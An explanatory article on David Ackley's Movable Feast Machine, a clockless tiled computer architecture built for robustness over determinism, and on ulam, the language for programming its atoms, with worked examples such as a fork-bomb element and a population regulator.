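# The Movable Feast Machine and the ulam programming language

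## Why design a computer whose parts are allowed to fail?

The Movable Feast Machine is an experimental computer design made of identical tiles. Each tile is a small computer that exchanges data only with its neighbours, and the machine has no central clock or global addresses. Its programs consist of many small pieces of data, called atoms, that act on their near surroundings. Programmers use a special language, ulam, to define how atoms behave. Programmers of almost all other software assume that the hardware makes no mistakes, but the Movable Feast Machine's design drops that assumption.

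David Ackley, a computer scientist with a background in machine learning, computer security and artificial life, developed the design with colleagues at the University of New Mexico. By 2024 he had moved to the Living Computation Foundation in Placitas, New Mexico.

*Indefinite Scalability for Living Computation* (Ackley, 2016) defines four terms central to Ackley's case for the machine. Hardware determinism is the guarantee that hardware either follows the rules of logic without error or stops the whole machine. Indefinite scalability means that a design has no internal size limit, so builders can extend it to any size without re-engineering it. In best-effort computing, hardware and software produce the best results they can, with no guarantee that those results are correct. Robust-first computing prioritizes surviving errors and damage over efficiency when writing programs. Ackley's central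 claim is that hardware determinism and indefinite scalability are incompatible, and that designers should give up determinism.

### Errors in a growing machine

Every physical device has some small chance of making an undetected error, and the chance that a computer makes one grows with its number of parts and its running time. Suppose, for illustration, that one hardware unit makes an average of one undetected error per trillion hours. A machine with a million such units that runs for 1,000 hours accumulates a billion unit-hours and averages 0.001 errors, so about one run in a thousand goes wrong. A machine with a billion of the same units that runs for 10,000 hours accumulates 10 trillion unit-hours and averages 10 errors. If the errors are independent, the chance of a run without any is about one in 22,000.

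The owner of the larger machine could buy better units, but each would have to be ten thousand times more reliable to bring the expected errors back to 0.001. Ackley grants that engineers can do this for any size fixed in advance. He argues that they cannot do it for a machine with no maximum size, because the machine will eventually outgrow whatever error rate they settled on. This claim is narrower than "determinism is failing", and it holds even if every computer now in use works perfectly.

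John von Neumann, the mathematician whose scheme of a processor attached to a memory most computers still follow, worked on the problem early. Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked how far a network of faulty parts could be trusted. His basic part was the majority organ, a component with three input lines whose output takes the value that at least two of the inputs carry. Feed it three copies of the same signal, each wrong with probability n, independently of the others, and let the organ itself malfunction with probability e. The output can be wrong only if the organ malfunctions or at least two inputs are wrong. Any given pair of inputs is wrong together with probability n², and there are three pairs, so the output error is at most e + 3n². The organ therefore improves on its inputs whenever

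e + 3n² < n.

With e = 0.01 and n = 0.05, the left side is 0.01 + 0.0075 = 0.0175, about a third of the input error. (Von Neumann's sharper bound, e + (1 − 2e)(3n² − 2n³), gives 0.0171.) A second round of voting, on three independent signals with that error rate, reduces the error to about 0.0109. With further rounds it settles near 0.0103. It can never fall below 0.01, because the organ that delivers the final answer fails one time in a hundred. If e is 1/6 or more, voting makes every signal worse, and repeated rounds bring the error rate toward 1/2.

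To protect a whole network in this way, von Neumann had to triple the number of organs for each step in its longest chain of operations, so a chain of 20 steps needs about 3.5 billion organs for every one in the original network. He called the procedure impractical and went on to a better one, multiplexing, which carries each signal on a large bundle of lines and takes the value that most of them show. If the parts are good enough to begin with, adding lines can make the final error as small as the designer likes. Both schemes depend on errors striking the lines independently, because a majority vote can't correct an error that most of the copies share.

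### Reliable hardware, fragile software

Computer makers instead built parts so reliable that programmers could forget about errors. In *Robustness in computer science*, a set of lecture slides, Ackley (2011) calls this arrangement a Faustian bargain in which hardware shall be reliable and software shall be efficient. Digital hardware is full of redundancy, with a whole wire for each bit and amplifiers everywhere to suppress noise, but efficient software strips redundancy away. It computes an intermediate result once, stores it and reuses it, so one wrong value can corrupt everything computed from it. Better hardware makes wrong values rarer but doesn't help software cope with them, and a bug or an attacker can introduce one even when the hardware works flawlessly.

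In *Beyond efficiency*, Ackley (2013) had three well-known algorithms sort 1,000 shuffled decks of cards, using a comparison step that gave a random answer 10% of the time. He scored each result by adding up how far every card lay from its proper place, so a perfect deck scores 0 and a completely reversed one scores 1,352. Quick sort and merge sort, the efficient algorithms, did much worse than bubble sort, which programming teachers use as an example of inefficiency. The efficient algorithms move cards a long way based on a single comparison. Bubble sort goes over the deck repeatedly and swaps only neighbouring cards, so a later comparison often repairs an earlier mistake, and a mistake that survives has moved a card by only one place.

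Ackley also tried repeating each comparison six times and taking the most common answer, which made quick sort and merge sort competitive with bubble sort. He then added a second fault that made the comparison step repeat its previous answer half the time. Bubble sort's error rose to nearly 90, while quick sort's passed 550 and merge sort's passed 650. Even with six-fold comparisons, the errors of quick sort and merge sort stayed above 250. Voting failed because the faults were no longer independent, as von Neumann's method requires.

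The test shows that efficiency and robustness can conflict. It is less useful as a guide to what to use in practice, because the faults hit only the comparisons, while the memory and loop counters of all three programs worked perfectly, and bubble sort's slowness doesn't matter for 52 cards. Ackley estimates that bubble sort would take years to sort a billion items, compared with less than ten minutes for quick sort on his laptop.

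A critic may also ask which faults a robust program is supposed to survive. *The Path to Best Effort* (Mannon, 2018), a piece of speculative fiction that Ackley published under a pseudonym, dramatizes this exchange. A defender of efficient software demands an error model before discussing anything, and the reply is that nobody can supply one because best-effort hardware may fail in any way at all. This reply seems to dismiss the question too quickly, since no program survives the failure of every tile at once, and the card test needed two specific fault models before it could produce a number.

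### What unlimited growth rules out

Indefinite scalability tolerates limits from outside. The owner of a machine may stop adding tiles when money, floor space, power or cooling runs out, but the design itself must never be the reason. Taken strictly, the rule forbids a good deal of ordinary computer engineering, as Ackley spells out:

- **A global clock.** No signal outruns light, which covers about ten centimetres in one tick of a 3 GHz clock. Past some size, distant tiles cannot keep step.
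- **Unique addresses.** An address of fixed width can name only so many places.
- **Global links of fixed latency.** The speed of light excludes these as well, along with the hierarchies and hypercubes that engineers build from them.
- **A global reset.** The machine has no single moment at which all of it starts up.

According to the lecture slides, the machine must also work while its builders are still extending it, and no point in space or time may be privileged. Programs therefore have to locate things relative to their own positions.

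A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each of which changes state by a rule that depends only on nearby cells. The textbook version fails the test even though its communication is local enough, because it assumes that every cell follows the rule without error. Ackley thinks some probabilistic versions, in which the rule involves chance, could pass.

The internet fails too. Its newer addressing scheme, IPv6, has more than 10^38 addresses, but Ackley still classes it as "merely finite", for two reasons. First, if designers could argue that a limit is big enough in practice, the rule would no longer settle which designs qualify. Second, a limit tends to cause trouble long before anyone reaches it. A design with globally unique names needs some authority to assign them and look them up, and it risks confused and forged names. Ackley thinks the internet could meet the requirement through heavy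 use of anycasting, in which an address stands for a kind of service and the network passes each request to some machine that offers it. A finite list of services could then cover any number of machines.

### From failing parts to artificial life

If the hardware will not guarantee correctness, something else has to keep programs going. Ackley and Small (2014), in *Indefinitely Scalable Computing = Artificial Life Engineering*, put their answer in the title as an equation. Ackley's 2016 summary draws on that paper, and in the summary's version the reasoning goes roughly like this:

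1. A machine that can grow without limit reaches a size at which some of its parts are always failing.
2. Nobody can halt and restart the whole of it for repairs.
3. A program that exists in one copy on one patch of hardware will therefore lose part of itself sooner or later.
4. To last, a program must repair damage, keep copies of itself and move, including onto new tiles as people add them.
5. No central supervisor can direct this, so each piece of the program must act on what it finds nearby.
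6. Growth, healing, reproduction and migration out of local interactions are what researchers in artificial life study, the field that builds systems with lifelike behaviour.

The authors therefore conclude that programming such a machine means doing artificial life as a branch of engineering. In a note for the Computing Community Consortium, Ackley adds that he wants to use reproduction, growth and healing as tools to get a job done, and is not modelling any particular creature.

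The claims about failure are well supported. Gács (1986), in work on reliable computation with unreliable cellular automata, likewise starts from the fact that stored information decays anywhere in such a machine and needs active maintenance. It is more doubtful that the program must do the repairs just because something must. Von Neumann's construction took any network and returned an equivalent one with protection built in, so the original's designer didn't need to know about the protection. A similar layer might also protect programs on an unlimited machine. Ackley, Cannon and Williams (2013), in *A Movable Architecture for Robust Spatial Computing*, argue instead that robustness has to extend from the hardware up towards the end user. The card test gives them some support, since a generic fix worked against independent faults and failed against sticky ones, but it doesn't prove that no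 hidden layer could do the job.

### Objections

In May 2011, Ackley presented *Pursue Robust Indefinite Scalability* (Ackley and Cannon, 2011) to operating-systems researchers at the HotOS workshop in Napa Valley. He won a prize there for the most outrageous opinion, according to Akoush, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2011) in *Conference Reports*. One criticism was that the hardware would cost too much for the computing it delivered. Asked what the machine could compute, Ackley named stochastic flow sorting, in which data stream through the grid and come out in rough order, a modest claim for a general-purpose architecture. Asked whether anyone could quantify the errors in its output, he agreed that this was hard and said that replication and repetition could reduce them. The paper answers the complaint that the machine would be too painful to program with "You might well be right. Let's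 find out," as quoted in High Scalability's *Pursue robust indefinite scalability with the Movable Feast Machine*.

A more basic complaint, which Ackley says in Wilson and Ackley (2024), *Dialogues on Natural Code*, that he has heard, is that without determinism there is no computation at all. He replies that determinism was always an illusion, since a cosmic ray can flip a bit in any computer, and that code with a 51% chance of working may still be worth running repeatedly for its small edge. But raising 51% to 99% by majority vote takes roughly 13,500 independent runs. Von Neumann's result is a better reply, because it shows that faulty parts can carry out a definite logical function with a known bound on the error. Ackley also keeps determinism on a small scale, since each brief update of a small neighbourhood of the grid runs as ordinary serial code. He gives up the promise that millions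 of these updates will add up to one predictable result. He thinks that promise has also skewed artificial intelligence research by giving the "neats", who favour clean formal methods, an advantage over the "scruffies", who put together whatever works.

An engineer could object that a very large finite limit is good enough. This is a strong objection to the ban on unique addresses, because IPv6 could assign more than 600 quadrillion addresses to every square millimetre of the Earth's surface, so anyone building on this planet would run out of space before running out of addresses. Ackley's refusal to hear appeals to practical sufficiency is a rule of the exercise and gives such a builder no reason to change course, and he says himself that his claim that every internal limit does harm of its own is anecdotal. The objection is weaker for reliability, because machines can actually reach that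 limit. Ackley points to supercomputing, where undetected errors had already become a practical concern, although the worst fears have not come true. Mannon's history describes predictions that a machine capable of a billion billion calculations per second might spend most of its time saving its work and restarting after crashes, but the Frontier supercomputer in Tennessee passed that speed in 2022 with conventional processors.

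Moreno (2020), in *Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability*, sympathises with the goal of indefinite scalability. Moreno wants far more computing power for research on open-ended evolution, the attempt to build artificial systems that go on producing new and more complex things, and proposes starting with the parallel clusters that laboratories already own. The precedent is AlexNet, the image-recognition network that showed what neural networks could do on ordinary graphics processors; special hardware for neural networks came later. Moreno concedes that clusters are not fault tolerant and cannot be extended arbitrarily. But they allow connections, forbidden by Ackley's rules, on which the number of hops between two processors grows only with the logarithm of the machine's size. A message needs about 1,000 hops to cross a square grid of a million processors, while 40 are enough in a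 binary tree of the same size.

How much that matters depends on which parts need to communicate with each other. Moreno's analysis finds that for generic "small-world" networks, in which a few steps link any two members, the long-distance links cut the growth in hops from polynomial to logarithmic. For a network ideally arranged on a two- or three-dimensional grid, they do not guarantee that the average number of hops grows more slowly. Moreno's prototype ran on a single multiprocessor, so it did not test whether existing clusters will serve. The objection gives a researcher with a fixed budget a good reason to postpone work on machines of unlimited size, but it does not refute Ackley's argument about them.

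### The claim about security

Ackley emphasizes security at least as much as scale. He says deterministic machines are predictable to an attacker, who can rehearse an exploit at home and expect it to work the same way elsewhere. Efficient software then magnifies whatever the attacker changes. Ackley notes that a random fault is unlikely to corrupt a machine indefinitely, but an attacker chooses faults for that purpose. Software that keeps checking and rebuilding itself should give attackers less leverage, a benefit he compares to that of sanitation for public health rather than a miracle cure.

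This remains an argument, since neither the 2013 essay nor the 2016 summary reports an attack on a best-effort machine or a comparison with a conventional one. The summary also includes an example that counts against it, a complete ulam program of a few lines, called a "fork bomb", that writes copies of itself into neighbouring positions regardless of what they already hold. Hostile code can reproduce too, and a machine with no central authority relies on whatever software is nearby to stop it.

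## How does the Movable Feast Machine run without a clock or a centre?

Every program on the Movable Feast Machine, including a fork bomb, works by making small changes to one patch of the grid at a time. In the abstract of a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, Ackley described traditional computers as "deterministic, synchronous, centralized, and bounded". His design changes all four properties.

### From site to tile

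The smallest unit is the site, a position on a two-dimensional grid that holds one atom or is empty. An atom is a fixed-size string of bits, some of which give its type, or element. All atoms of the same element run the same program, and the remaining bits store each atom's data for that program. In Ackley's sorting machine, for example, a data atom carries a 32-bit number. The number of type bits limits how many elements there can be, but not the size of the machine, because any number of atoms can share a type.

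When an atom's program runs, it can read and change only the sites in its event window, the patch of grid centred on the atom. The window's contents may have changed by the next time the program runs.

The usual figures for the version of the machine programmed in ulam are 41 sites per window and 96 bits per atom. A window consists of the centre and every site within four horizontal or vertical steps of it: 4 sites at one step, 8 at two, 12 at three and 16 at four. Together they hold 41 × 96 = 3,936 bits. Ackley's 2016 summary gives neither figure, but its statement that a window involves "thousands of bits" is consistent with both. The atom's size is less certain than the window's. *Dave Ackley's T2-Tile Project, First Thoughts* (2019), a hardware designer's blog post, gives it as 64 bits with a question mark, which would make a window of 2,624 bits. Either size leaves room to spare for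 some ambitious programs. In *Digital protocells with dynamic size, position, and topology* (2018), Ackley built a mobile cell-like structure whose interior left dozens of bits per atom unused.

A tile is a small conventional computer that manages many sites. Its non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, holds a control program that is identical on every tile. Its volatile memory holds the tile's patch of the grid. As Mannon explains in the nonfiction part of the history, grouping sites this way makes the hardware easier to handle and spreads the cost of a processor over many sites.

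Conventional computers assign processing, memory and communication to separate, fixed regions of hardware. Ackley and Cannon instead attach these functions to movable patterns of bits. A wire in their machine is a line of atoms that can shift from one tile to the next. But the code that controls those atoms stays in the tiles, so a programmer who invents a new element must get its code onto every tile its atoms might reach. This is awkward in a machine without a centre, unless the code also spreads from neighbour to neighbour.

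### One event, step by step

An event is one run of the program of the atom at a chosen site. Each tile repeats the following loop:

1. The control program picks one of the tile's own sites at random.
2. If the event could change a site that a neighbouring tile has copied, the control program tries to obtain a lock from that neighbour.
3. It reads the type bits of the atom at the chosen site.
4. It runs that element's program, which treats the event window as ordinary memory.
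5. It writes the changes into the tile's memory.
6. It sends the neighbour any changes to sites that the neighbour owns or has copied.
7. It releases the lock.

Suppose a tile has 40 by 40 sites (a size chosen only for illustration), and the control program picks an atom at row 20, column 20, whose program moves it into an empty adjacent site. The window extends four sites in each direction, far from any sites that neighbouring tiles have copied, so the tile needs no lock. The site to the east is empty, so the atom's program writes the atom there and clears the old site. No other tile receives a message about the move.

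If the same atom is in column 40, at the tile's eastern edge, the site to its east belongs to the next tile. The atom's program can still read that site because each tile keeps a cache, a local copy of its neighbours' nearest sites. The first tile obtains a lock from its neighbour. While the first tile holds the lock, the neighbour can run events deep in its interior, but none that might touch the shared border. The program makes the same two changes as before, and the first tile sends both to the neighbour. The neighbour writes the atom into the site it owns and marks the atom's old site as empty in its cache. Without the lock, the neighbour might have moved one of its own atoms into the empty destination site at the same moment, and one of the two atoms would have vanished.

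A tile needs locks more often than this example suggests. With windows that reach four sites from their centre, each tile's cache must cover the four nearest columns of its neighbour. An event centred in the eighth column from the edge can change sites in the fourth, which the neighbour caches, so it needs a lock even though its whole window lies inside the tile. On a tile of 40 by 40 sites, only events centred in the middle 24 by 24 need no lock, and 64% of events need at least one. On a tile of 80 by 80, the share falls to 36%.

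Ackley writes that tiles race each other for these locks and "seek" consistent caches, so consistency isn't guaranteed. If a link breaks after the first tile has cleared the atom's old site but before the neighbour has received the update, the atom disappears. The machine keeps running, and the surrounding software has to cope with the loss.

The race may be harder to resolve in circuits than in a simulator, which can just pick the winner. A second post on the same blog, *The T2-Tile Project, Publications, Race Conditions, and Breaking Symmetry in Asynchronous Arrays* (2019), considers two processors that contact each other at the same instant. On such short timescales, digital electronics starts to behave like analog electronics, and the theoretical solutions may no longer apply. The post suggests giving messages a preferred direction, or having all messages flow one way for a while and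 then the other. Alternating directions across the whole machine would bring back something like a global clock, so a preferred direction, which each tile can apply locally, fits Ackley's rules better.

### Simultaneous events and the count of time

When two events' windows share no site, neither program reads anything the other writes, so the result is the same whichever runs first, and the machine can safely run both at once. For windows that reach four steps from their centres, this holds whenever the two centres are at least nine steps apart. Each tile's processor runs its own events one at a time, so the parallelism comes from having many tiles.

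The size of the window also limits how many events can run at once. Diamonds of 41 sites fit on a grid without gaps, so at most one site in 41 can be the centre of an event at any moment. A machine with a processor at every site would leave at least 40 of every 41 processors idle, which is a strong reason to let each processor serve many sites.

The machine has no shared clock, so the grid doesn't advance in numbered steps. Researchers measure its progress in average events per site (AEPS), the total number of events divided by the number of sites. On a grid of 10,000 sites, 1,000 AEPS means 10 million events. AEPS doesn't depend on how long the computer took, so researchers can use it to compare slow and fast simulations.

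AEPS is only an average. Because sites are chosen at random, about 37% have had no events after 1 AEPS, and about one in 150 still has had none after 5. The relative differences between sites shrink with time, and by 1,000 AEPS about 95% of sites have had between 937 and 1,063 events. Differences between tiles don't shrink in this way. If one of two equal-sized tiles runs twice as fast as the other, one has reached 1,333 and the other 667 when the average is 1,000.

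Ackley's 2011 slides connect AEPS with ordinary time through the average event rate, which is a tile's events per second divided by its number of sites. A tile of 1,600 sites that completes 16,000 events per second has a rate of 10, so it needs 100 seconds to reach 1,000 AEPS. One of Ackley's simulated data switches took roughly 1,000 AEPS to assemble itself. If the same processor served 6,400 sites, it would need 400 seconds. Larger tiles do less locking work and use less hardware per site, but everything on them happens more slowly.

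### How it differs from an ordinary cellular automaton

Ackley and colleagues describe the machine as "in the spirit of an object-oriented asynchronous cellular automata". In object-oriented programming, each piece of data belongs to a type with its own behaviour, much as atoms belong to elements. A Hacker News comment by DonHopkins says the machine differs from ordinary cellular automata in its timing, its randomness, the size of its neighbourhood and its power to change neighbouring cells.

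An ordinary cellular automaton updates all its cells at once. A program that simulates one usually keeps two copies of the grid, so that every new state depends only on old ones. Asynchronous versions drop the rule that all cells update together. *Asynchronism in Cellular Automata* (2025) distinguishes a fully asynchronous scheme, which updates one cell at a time, from one that updates a random selection of one or more cells at each step. A single tile of the Movable Feast Machine follows the one-at-a-time scheme, while a machine of many tiles has several events in progress at once and no common step.

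Theorists have proved that an asynchronous automaton can always imitate a synchronous one, but Mannon points out that the constructions in these proofs need the hardware to behave deterministically across the whole grid. In a common construction, each cell keeps a small step counter and waits for any neighbour that has fallen behind, so one dead cell stops its neighbours, which then stop theirs.

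Randomness enters the machine through the choice of sites, the races for locks and programs that make random choices. Two runs from the same starting grid will normally have different histories, whereas in the ordinary automaton the starting grid and the rule determine everything that follows.

An event window is too large for a table to hold the machine's rules. In Conway's Game of Life, the best-known cellular automaton, a cell's next state depends on nine cells of one bit each. These have 2⁹ = 512 possible arrangements, so a table with 512 rows can hold the entire rule. An event window of 3,936 bits has 2³⁹³⁶ possible arrangements, or about 10¹¹⁸⁵. Even with 64-bit atoms, the table would need about 10⁷⁹⁰ rows, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ physical atoms. The machine therefore computes each result when needed, by running an ordinary serial program chosen by the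 centre atom's type bits. Ackley considers such programs much more intuitive to write than rule tables, because nothing else can change the window while the code is running.

An ordinary cellular automaton rule changes only the cell at the centre, which makes movement difficult. For a particle to move one cell east, one application of the rule must empty its old cell and another must fill the next cell. If the cells update at different times, the particle can end up in both places or in neither. An event in the Movable Feast Machine makes both changes together, but it needs exclusive use of its window. Graphics processors are good at ordinary cellular automata because they can compute every cell's new value independently, but they are much less suited to events that may write anywhere in a window.

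### From prototype boards to T2 tiles

Most of what researchers know about the machine comes from simulation. The simulator is part of a free software library, *C++ implementation of the Movable Feast Machine computer architecture*, so anyone with a conventional computer can run it. When a paper reports that a structure spread across four tiles, those tiles were usually simulated on a single computer.

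The first hardware tile was the Illuminato X Machina (IXM), which was briefly on sale in 2009 and used ARM7TDMI processors, already old at the time. Ackley's 2016 summary illustrates the architecture with prototype hardware from that period. According to Mannon, the event-processing software and the benchmarks came a few years after the IXM, so nobody ever measured its event rate. In 2016 Ackley was still working "mostly in simulation" and hoped to load compiled ulam programs into live tiles soon.

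The next tile, the T2, was under construction by November 2019. *First Thoughts* welcomed it but called it a conundrum that the atoms run inside a virtual machine, which itself runs on the kind of classical computer Ackley wants to get away from. The post also argues that the simulator has advantages over independent processors. All its sites share one memory, so reading a neighbouring site adds no overhead, and all atoms can use a common library of code. Separate processors at each site would have to query their neighbours and keep their own copies of the code.

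These points apply fully only to a machine with one processor per site. Each of Ackley's tiles instead holds many sites in one memory, caches its neighbours' borders and stores its own copy of the control program. The remaining criticism is that a T2 tile operates correctly only while its conventional processor does. Ackley accepts this because he expects whole tiles to fail.

By September 2021 the T2 tiles were working. Hurst (2021), in *Why we might transform computers into "tiles"*, describes flat boxes with connectors on all four sides, which people can add to or remove from a running group, and shows seven of them running. This is good evidence that the tiles can run together without any one tile in charge. But seven tiles are too few to show how the design behaves at scale, and Hurst reports neither an event rate nor any failures. Mannon's history gives a rate of 6.5 events per site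 per second for the T2, but that figure is part of the fiction, not a measurement. Ackley has published code for demonstrations on a T2 "tile matrix" under the title *These Are Not The Demos You Are Looking For*. He calls the collection messy and permanently unfinished, and it contains no results.

### What the hardware costs

One complaint at the 2011 HotOS workshop was that such hardware would cost too much for the computing it delivered, and that complaint has a solid basis. To move one atom by one site, a tile must make a random choice, perhaps obtain a lock, run a program and update its neighbours' copies, whereas a conventional processor can move a number in memory with an instruction or two. Ackley and Cannon don't claim to compete on efficiency. In a passage that High Scalability quotes, they rank ease of programming "well ahead of" maximally efficient tile hardware. Ackley adds that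 the tiles need only conventional manufacturing, so building them doesn't require a breakthrough in materials.

He has also proposed measures that suit a machine without a fixed size. Besides the average event rate, his slides define two others:

- **Peak computational density** is a tile's processing speed, in millions of instructions per second, divided by its mass in milligrams. Ackley calls one unit of this a "stross", after the science-fiction writer Charles Stross. He estimated 4.4 thousandths of a stross for the IXM, or 4.4 million instructions per second for each gram, and 26 thousandths for the XMOS XK1, a different board.
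- **Peak communications velocity** is the distance between neighbouring tiles divided by the time a bit takes to pass from one to the next. If tiles stand 10 centimetres apart and a bit takes a millisecond, information travels at 100 metres per second and needs 10 seconds to cross a kilometre of machine.

Ackley (2013), in *Bespoke Physics for Living Technology*, developed measures of this kind further. They allow two tiles to be compared without specifying how many a buyer will eventually own, which a total speed for the whole machine would not. But none of the three includes a price, and density measures the processor's peak performance, before the control program, the locks and the repeated work of robust software use some of its capacity. To answer the complaint, someone would have to measure the cost of a useful result, such as a sorted stream of a given quality, on tiles and on a conventional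 computer.

The tiles might have an advantage in power consumption. The blog post on race conditions argues that power consumption will dominate the design of very large arrays, because their chips use power mainly when they switch, and a fast clock keeps them switching all the time. It proposes giving each processor a local oscillator that runs only when a neighbour contacts it. The saving would be smaller in the Movable Feast Machine as Ackley describes it, because every tile keeps picking sites at random whether or not there is useful work to do. So the complaint about cost still applies to any job that fits on a conventional computer.

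## How is an atom's behaviour written in ulam?

In a 2011 passage that High Scalability quotes, Ackley and Cannon planned to make the machine easy to program by giving programmers restricted but "still recognizable" versions of sequential code, integer arithmetic, pointers, classes and objects. David Ackley began work on ulam, the language that followed, in about 2014, and he and Elena S. Ackley introduced it in *Artificial life programming in the robust-first attractor* (2015).

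The paper calls this model of computation "active media". In a conventional computer, data stay in passive memory until the processor fetches them. In an active medium, the storage itself computes, as each atom does when an event occurs at its site. Probabilistic cellular automata are similar, but theorists usually keep their rules simple enough to analyse mathematically. The Ackleys gave up that simplicity so that people could write serious programs for a machine of any size. As a result, it is hard to prove what a large ulam program will do, and the 2015 paper calls its evidence from sample programs "anecdotal".

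### From source code to a running element

Ulam should look familiar to anyone who has used an object-oriented language such as Java. Its compiler translates a program into C++, gcc compiles the C++ into machine code, and the simulator loads the result. The ulam compiler is free software and is about 95% C++, according to GitHub's *ULAM*. Version 2 appeared in August 2016 and version 3 a year later, with packages for ARM processors as well as ordinary PCs. Version 3.0.9, from October 2017, fixed bugs and continued preparations for hardware tiles. It was still the latest release in the project's news in November 2020.

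A programmer defines an element much as a Java programmer defines a class. The definition can include data members, the variables that each atom of that element carries. Every data member has a fixed width in bits, so an `Unsigned(8)` holds a whole number from 0 to 255. All the data members have to fit into one atom alongside its type. In a toy data switch that Ackley built, each data cell carries a 32-bit payload and an 8-bit sequence number, which together use 40 of the atom's 96 bits.

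Elements can share code through inheritance, as classes do in other languages. They can also include quarks, which are reusable parts that cannot occupy a site by themselves. A quark might contain the code for drifting at random, and any element that needs to drift could include it.

A program represents the event window as an array, a numbered list of sites. Site 0 is the centre, and sites 1 to 40 are the rest of the window, nearest first. Each element has a function called `behave`, which the machine runs whenever it chooses a site that holds an atom of that element.

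### A complete element

The fork bomb is short enough to read in full:

```
element ForkBomb {
  EventWindow ew;
  Void behave() {
    ew[1] = ew[0];
  }
}
```

The first line names the element, and the second gives the event window the name `ew`. The third begins the `behave` function, where `Void` means that the function returns no value. The fourth copies the bits of the atom at the centre, `ew[0]`, which is the Fork Bomb itself, into site 1, replacing whatever was there. The bits include the atom's type, so the copy is another Fork Bomb and will behave the same way when its turn comes.

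Two of the three settings in the comment above the code make the simulator show the atom in red with the letters FB. The third, `\symmetries all`, makes the machine rotate or flip the window at random for each event. A square grid has eight such orientations, and each of the four adjacent sites is site 1 in two of them, so each neighbour has a one in four chance of receiving the Fork Bomb's copy. Without this setting, site 1 would always lie in the same direction, and a single Fork Bomb would produce a straight line of copies.

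With the setting, the copies spread outwards in a rough disc. Those in the middle only overwrite one another, while those at the edge make the disc larger, so its radius grows at a steady rate. A rough calculation gives about 0.6 sites per AEPS. At that speed, one Fork Bomb in the middle of a 100 by 100 grid would fill it in roughly 120 AEPS, overwriting any atoms of other elements that did not act to stop it.

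### What the programmer can rely on

Within one event, the programmer can rely on code running serially and deterministically. Some elements use random numbers, but the same window and the same random numbers always produce the same changes. Ackley points out that this determinism does not extend beyond a single event.

When an event ends, the code's temporary variables disappear, and only the bits it has written into atoms in the window remain. Those bits can be out of date by the next event. Suppose an atom records in its data members that a partner is two sites to the east. Before the atom's next event, the partner may drift away, another atom may overwrite it, or its tile may fail. A neighbour's event may also move the first atom. The program therefore has to check the site again before acting on the recorded position.

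Mannon describes the programmer's task as designing an agent that can decide "from a standing start" which of its possible actions is most likely to improve things. The programmer can make that decision easier by giving large regions of the grid a broad meaning, for example by treating one side as the input and the other as the output. An atom then needs to know only which way to go, not the exact position of anything far away.

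### Building with many atoms

Ackley divides the design of larger structures into three aspects:

- **Functional:** what each element does, and how many elements take part.
- **Spatial:** where the atoms are relative to one another, and whether they move. Atoms that never come within reach of each other cannot interact directly.
- **Temporal:** the order and speed of the processes. A structure may grow in stages, and some processes may run much more slowly than others.

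Differences in speed make a design easier to think about. A programmer working on one process can treat a much slower one as constant and assume that a much faster one has already reached equilibrium.

A small population regulator in Ackley's 2011 slides, which predate ulam, involves all three aspects. It has two elements, DReg (from "dynamic regulator") and Stem. A Stem only drifts. At each event, a DReg looks at one random neighbouring site and follows these rules:

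1. If the site is empty, the DReg creates another DReg there with odds of 1 in 1,000. Failing that, it creates a Stem there with odds of 1 in 200.
2. If the site holds a DReg, it erases that DReg with odds of 1 in 10.
3. If the site holds anything else, it erases the atom with odds of 1 in 100.

The DReg then drifts too. The slide starts the grid with a single DReg and asks what will happen.

That first DReg cannot erase itself, because its rules apply only to neighbouring sites. Once there are two, either can erase the other, but they cannot erase each other at the same moment, because their windows overlap. So on working hardware, the regulator's own rules can never eliminate the last DReg. A hardware fault or another element can, and the regulator will not recover from that, because Stems do not create anything.

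The long-run balance can be estimated with some simple algebra, which is not on Ackley's slides. Assume that drifting keeps the atoms well mixed, and let E, S and D be the fractions of sites that are empty, hold a Stem and hold a DReg. A DReg then finds an empty site with probability E, a Stem with probability S and another DReg with probability D. The number of DRegs stays steady when creation and erasure balance:

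E/1,000 = D/10, so D = E/100.

A DReg that finds an empty site tries to create a Stem in 999 cases out of 1,000, so the number of Stems stays steady when

0.999 × E/200 = S/100, so S = 0.4995E.

The three fractions must add up to 1:

E × (1 + 0.4995 + 0.01) = 1.

This gives E ≈ 0.662, S ≈ 0.331 and D ≈ 0.0066. A grid of 10,000 sites would then have roughly 6,600 empty sites, 3,300 Stems and 66 DRegs.

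DRegs regulate the Stem population without any atom counting it. If there are too many Stems, DRegs meet them more often and erase more than they create. If there are too few, DRegs find more empty sites and create more than they erase. The number of DRegs determines how fast this happens but doesn't affect the ratio of Stems to empty sites, because DRegs do all the creating and erasing.

Mixing is not quite perfect, as the estimate assumes, because a new DReg appears next to its parent. The two are unusually likely to meet again soon, and one may erase the other, so a real grid would probably have somewhat fewer DRegs than estimated. The figure for Stems should be more accurate, because a DReg that meets a Stem removes it only one time in a hundred.

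The regulator is also slow. On a nearly empty grid, the DReg population takes about 700 AEPS to double, so it needs more than 4,000 AEPS to grow from one to 66. Near the balance, a surplus or shortage of Stems takes about 10,000 AEPS to shrink by 63%, or 17 minutes on a tile that averages 10 events per site per second. This slowness can be an advantage. Ackley's sorting machine uses a regulator of this kind to control the number of sorting atoms, and it is slow enough that he can ignore it except when he considers long-term behaviour.

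Combining the regulator with other programs takes care because the third rule also applies to their atoms. At the estimated balance, some DReg examines any given site about once every 150 AEPS, so an atom of another element survives for about 15,000 AEPS on average. A structure that shares the grid with DRegs has to replace the atoms it loses. The regulator also cannot contain a Fork Bomb. A DReg with Fork Bombs on all four sides lasts about 1 AEPS on average, and it has only a 1% chance per event of erasing one of them.

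### Rules drawn as patterns

The DReg's rules depend on a single neighbour, so they are easy to express in ulam. Rules about the arrangement of several atoms are more awkward, because the programmer has to keep track of which site number lies where. Ackley created SPLAT to add two-dimensional patterns to ulam. According to his home page, the name stands for "Spatial Programming Language, ASCII Text".

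A SPLAT rule describes one arrangement of sites and the arrangement that should replace it. In a rule that moves an atom one site east, for example, the first arrangement would have the atom on the left and an empty site on the right, and the second would have them swapped. The equivalent ulam code would test one numbered site and then change two sites.

Ackley wrote his 2018 mobile protocell in SPLAT, and reports that letting the membranes around such cells split and fuse took very little code. He is assessing his own language, and membranes suit it well because much of their behaviour depends on shape. SPLAT would help less with the DReg, whose behaviour depends mainly on probabilities.

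### Is it too painful to program?

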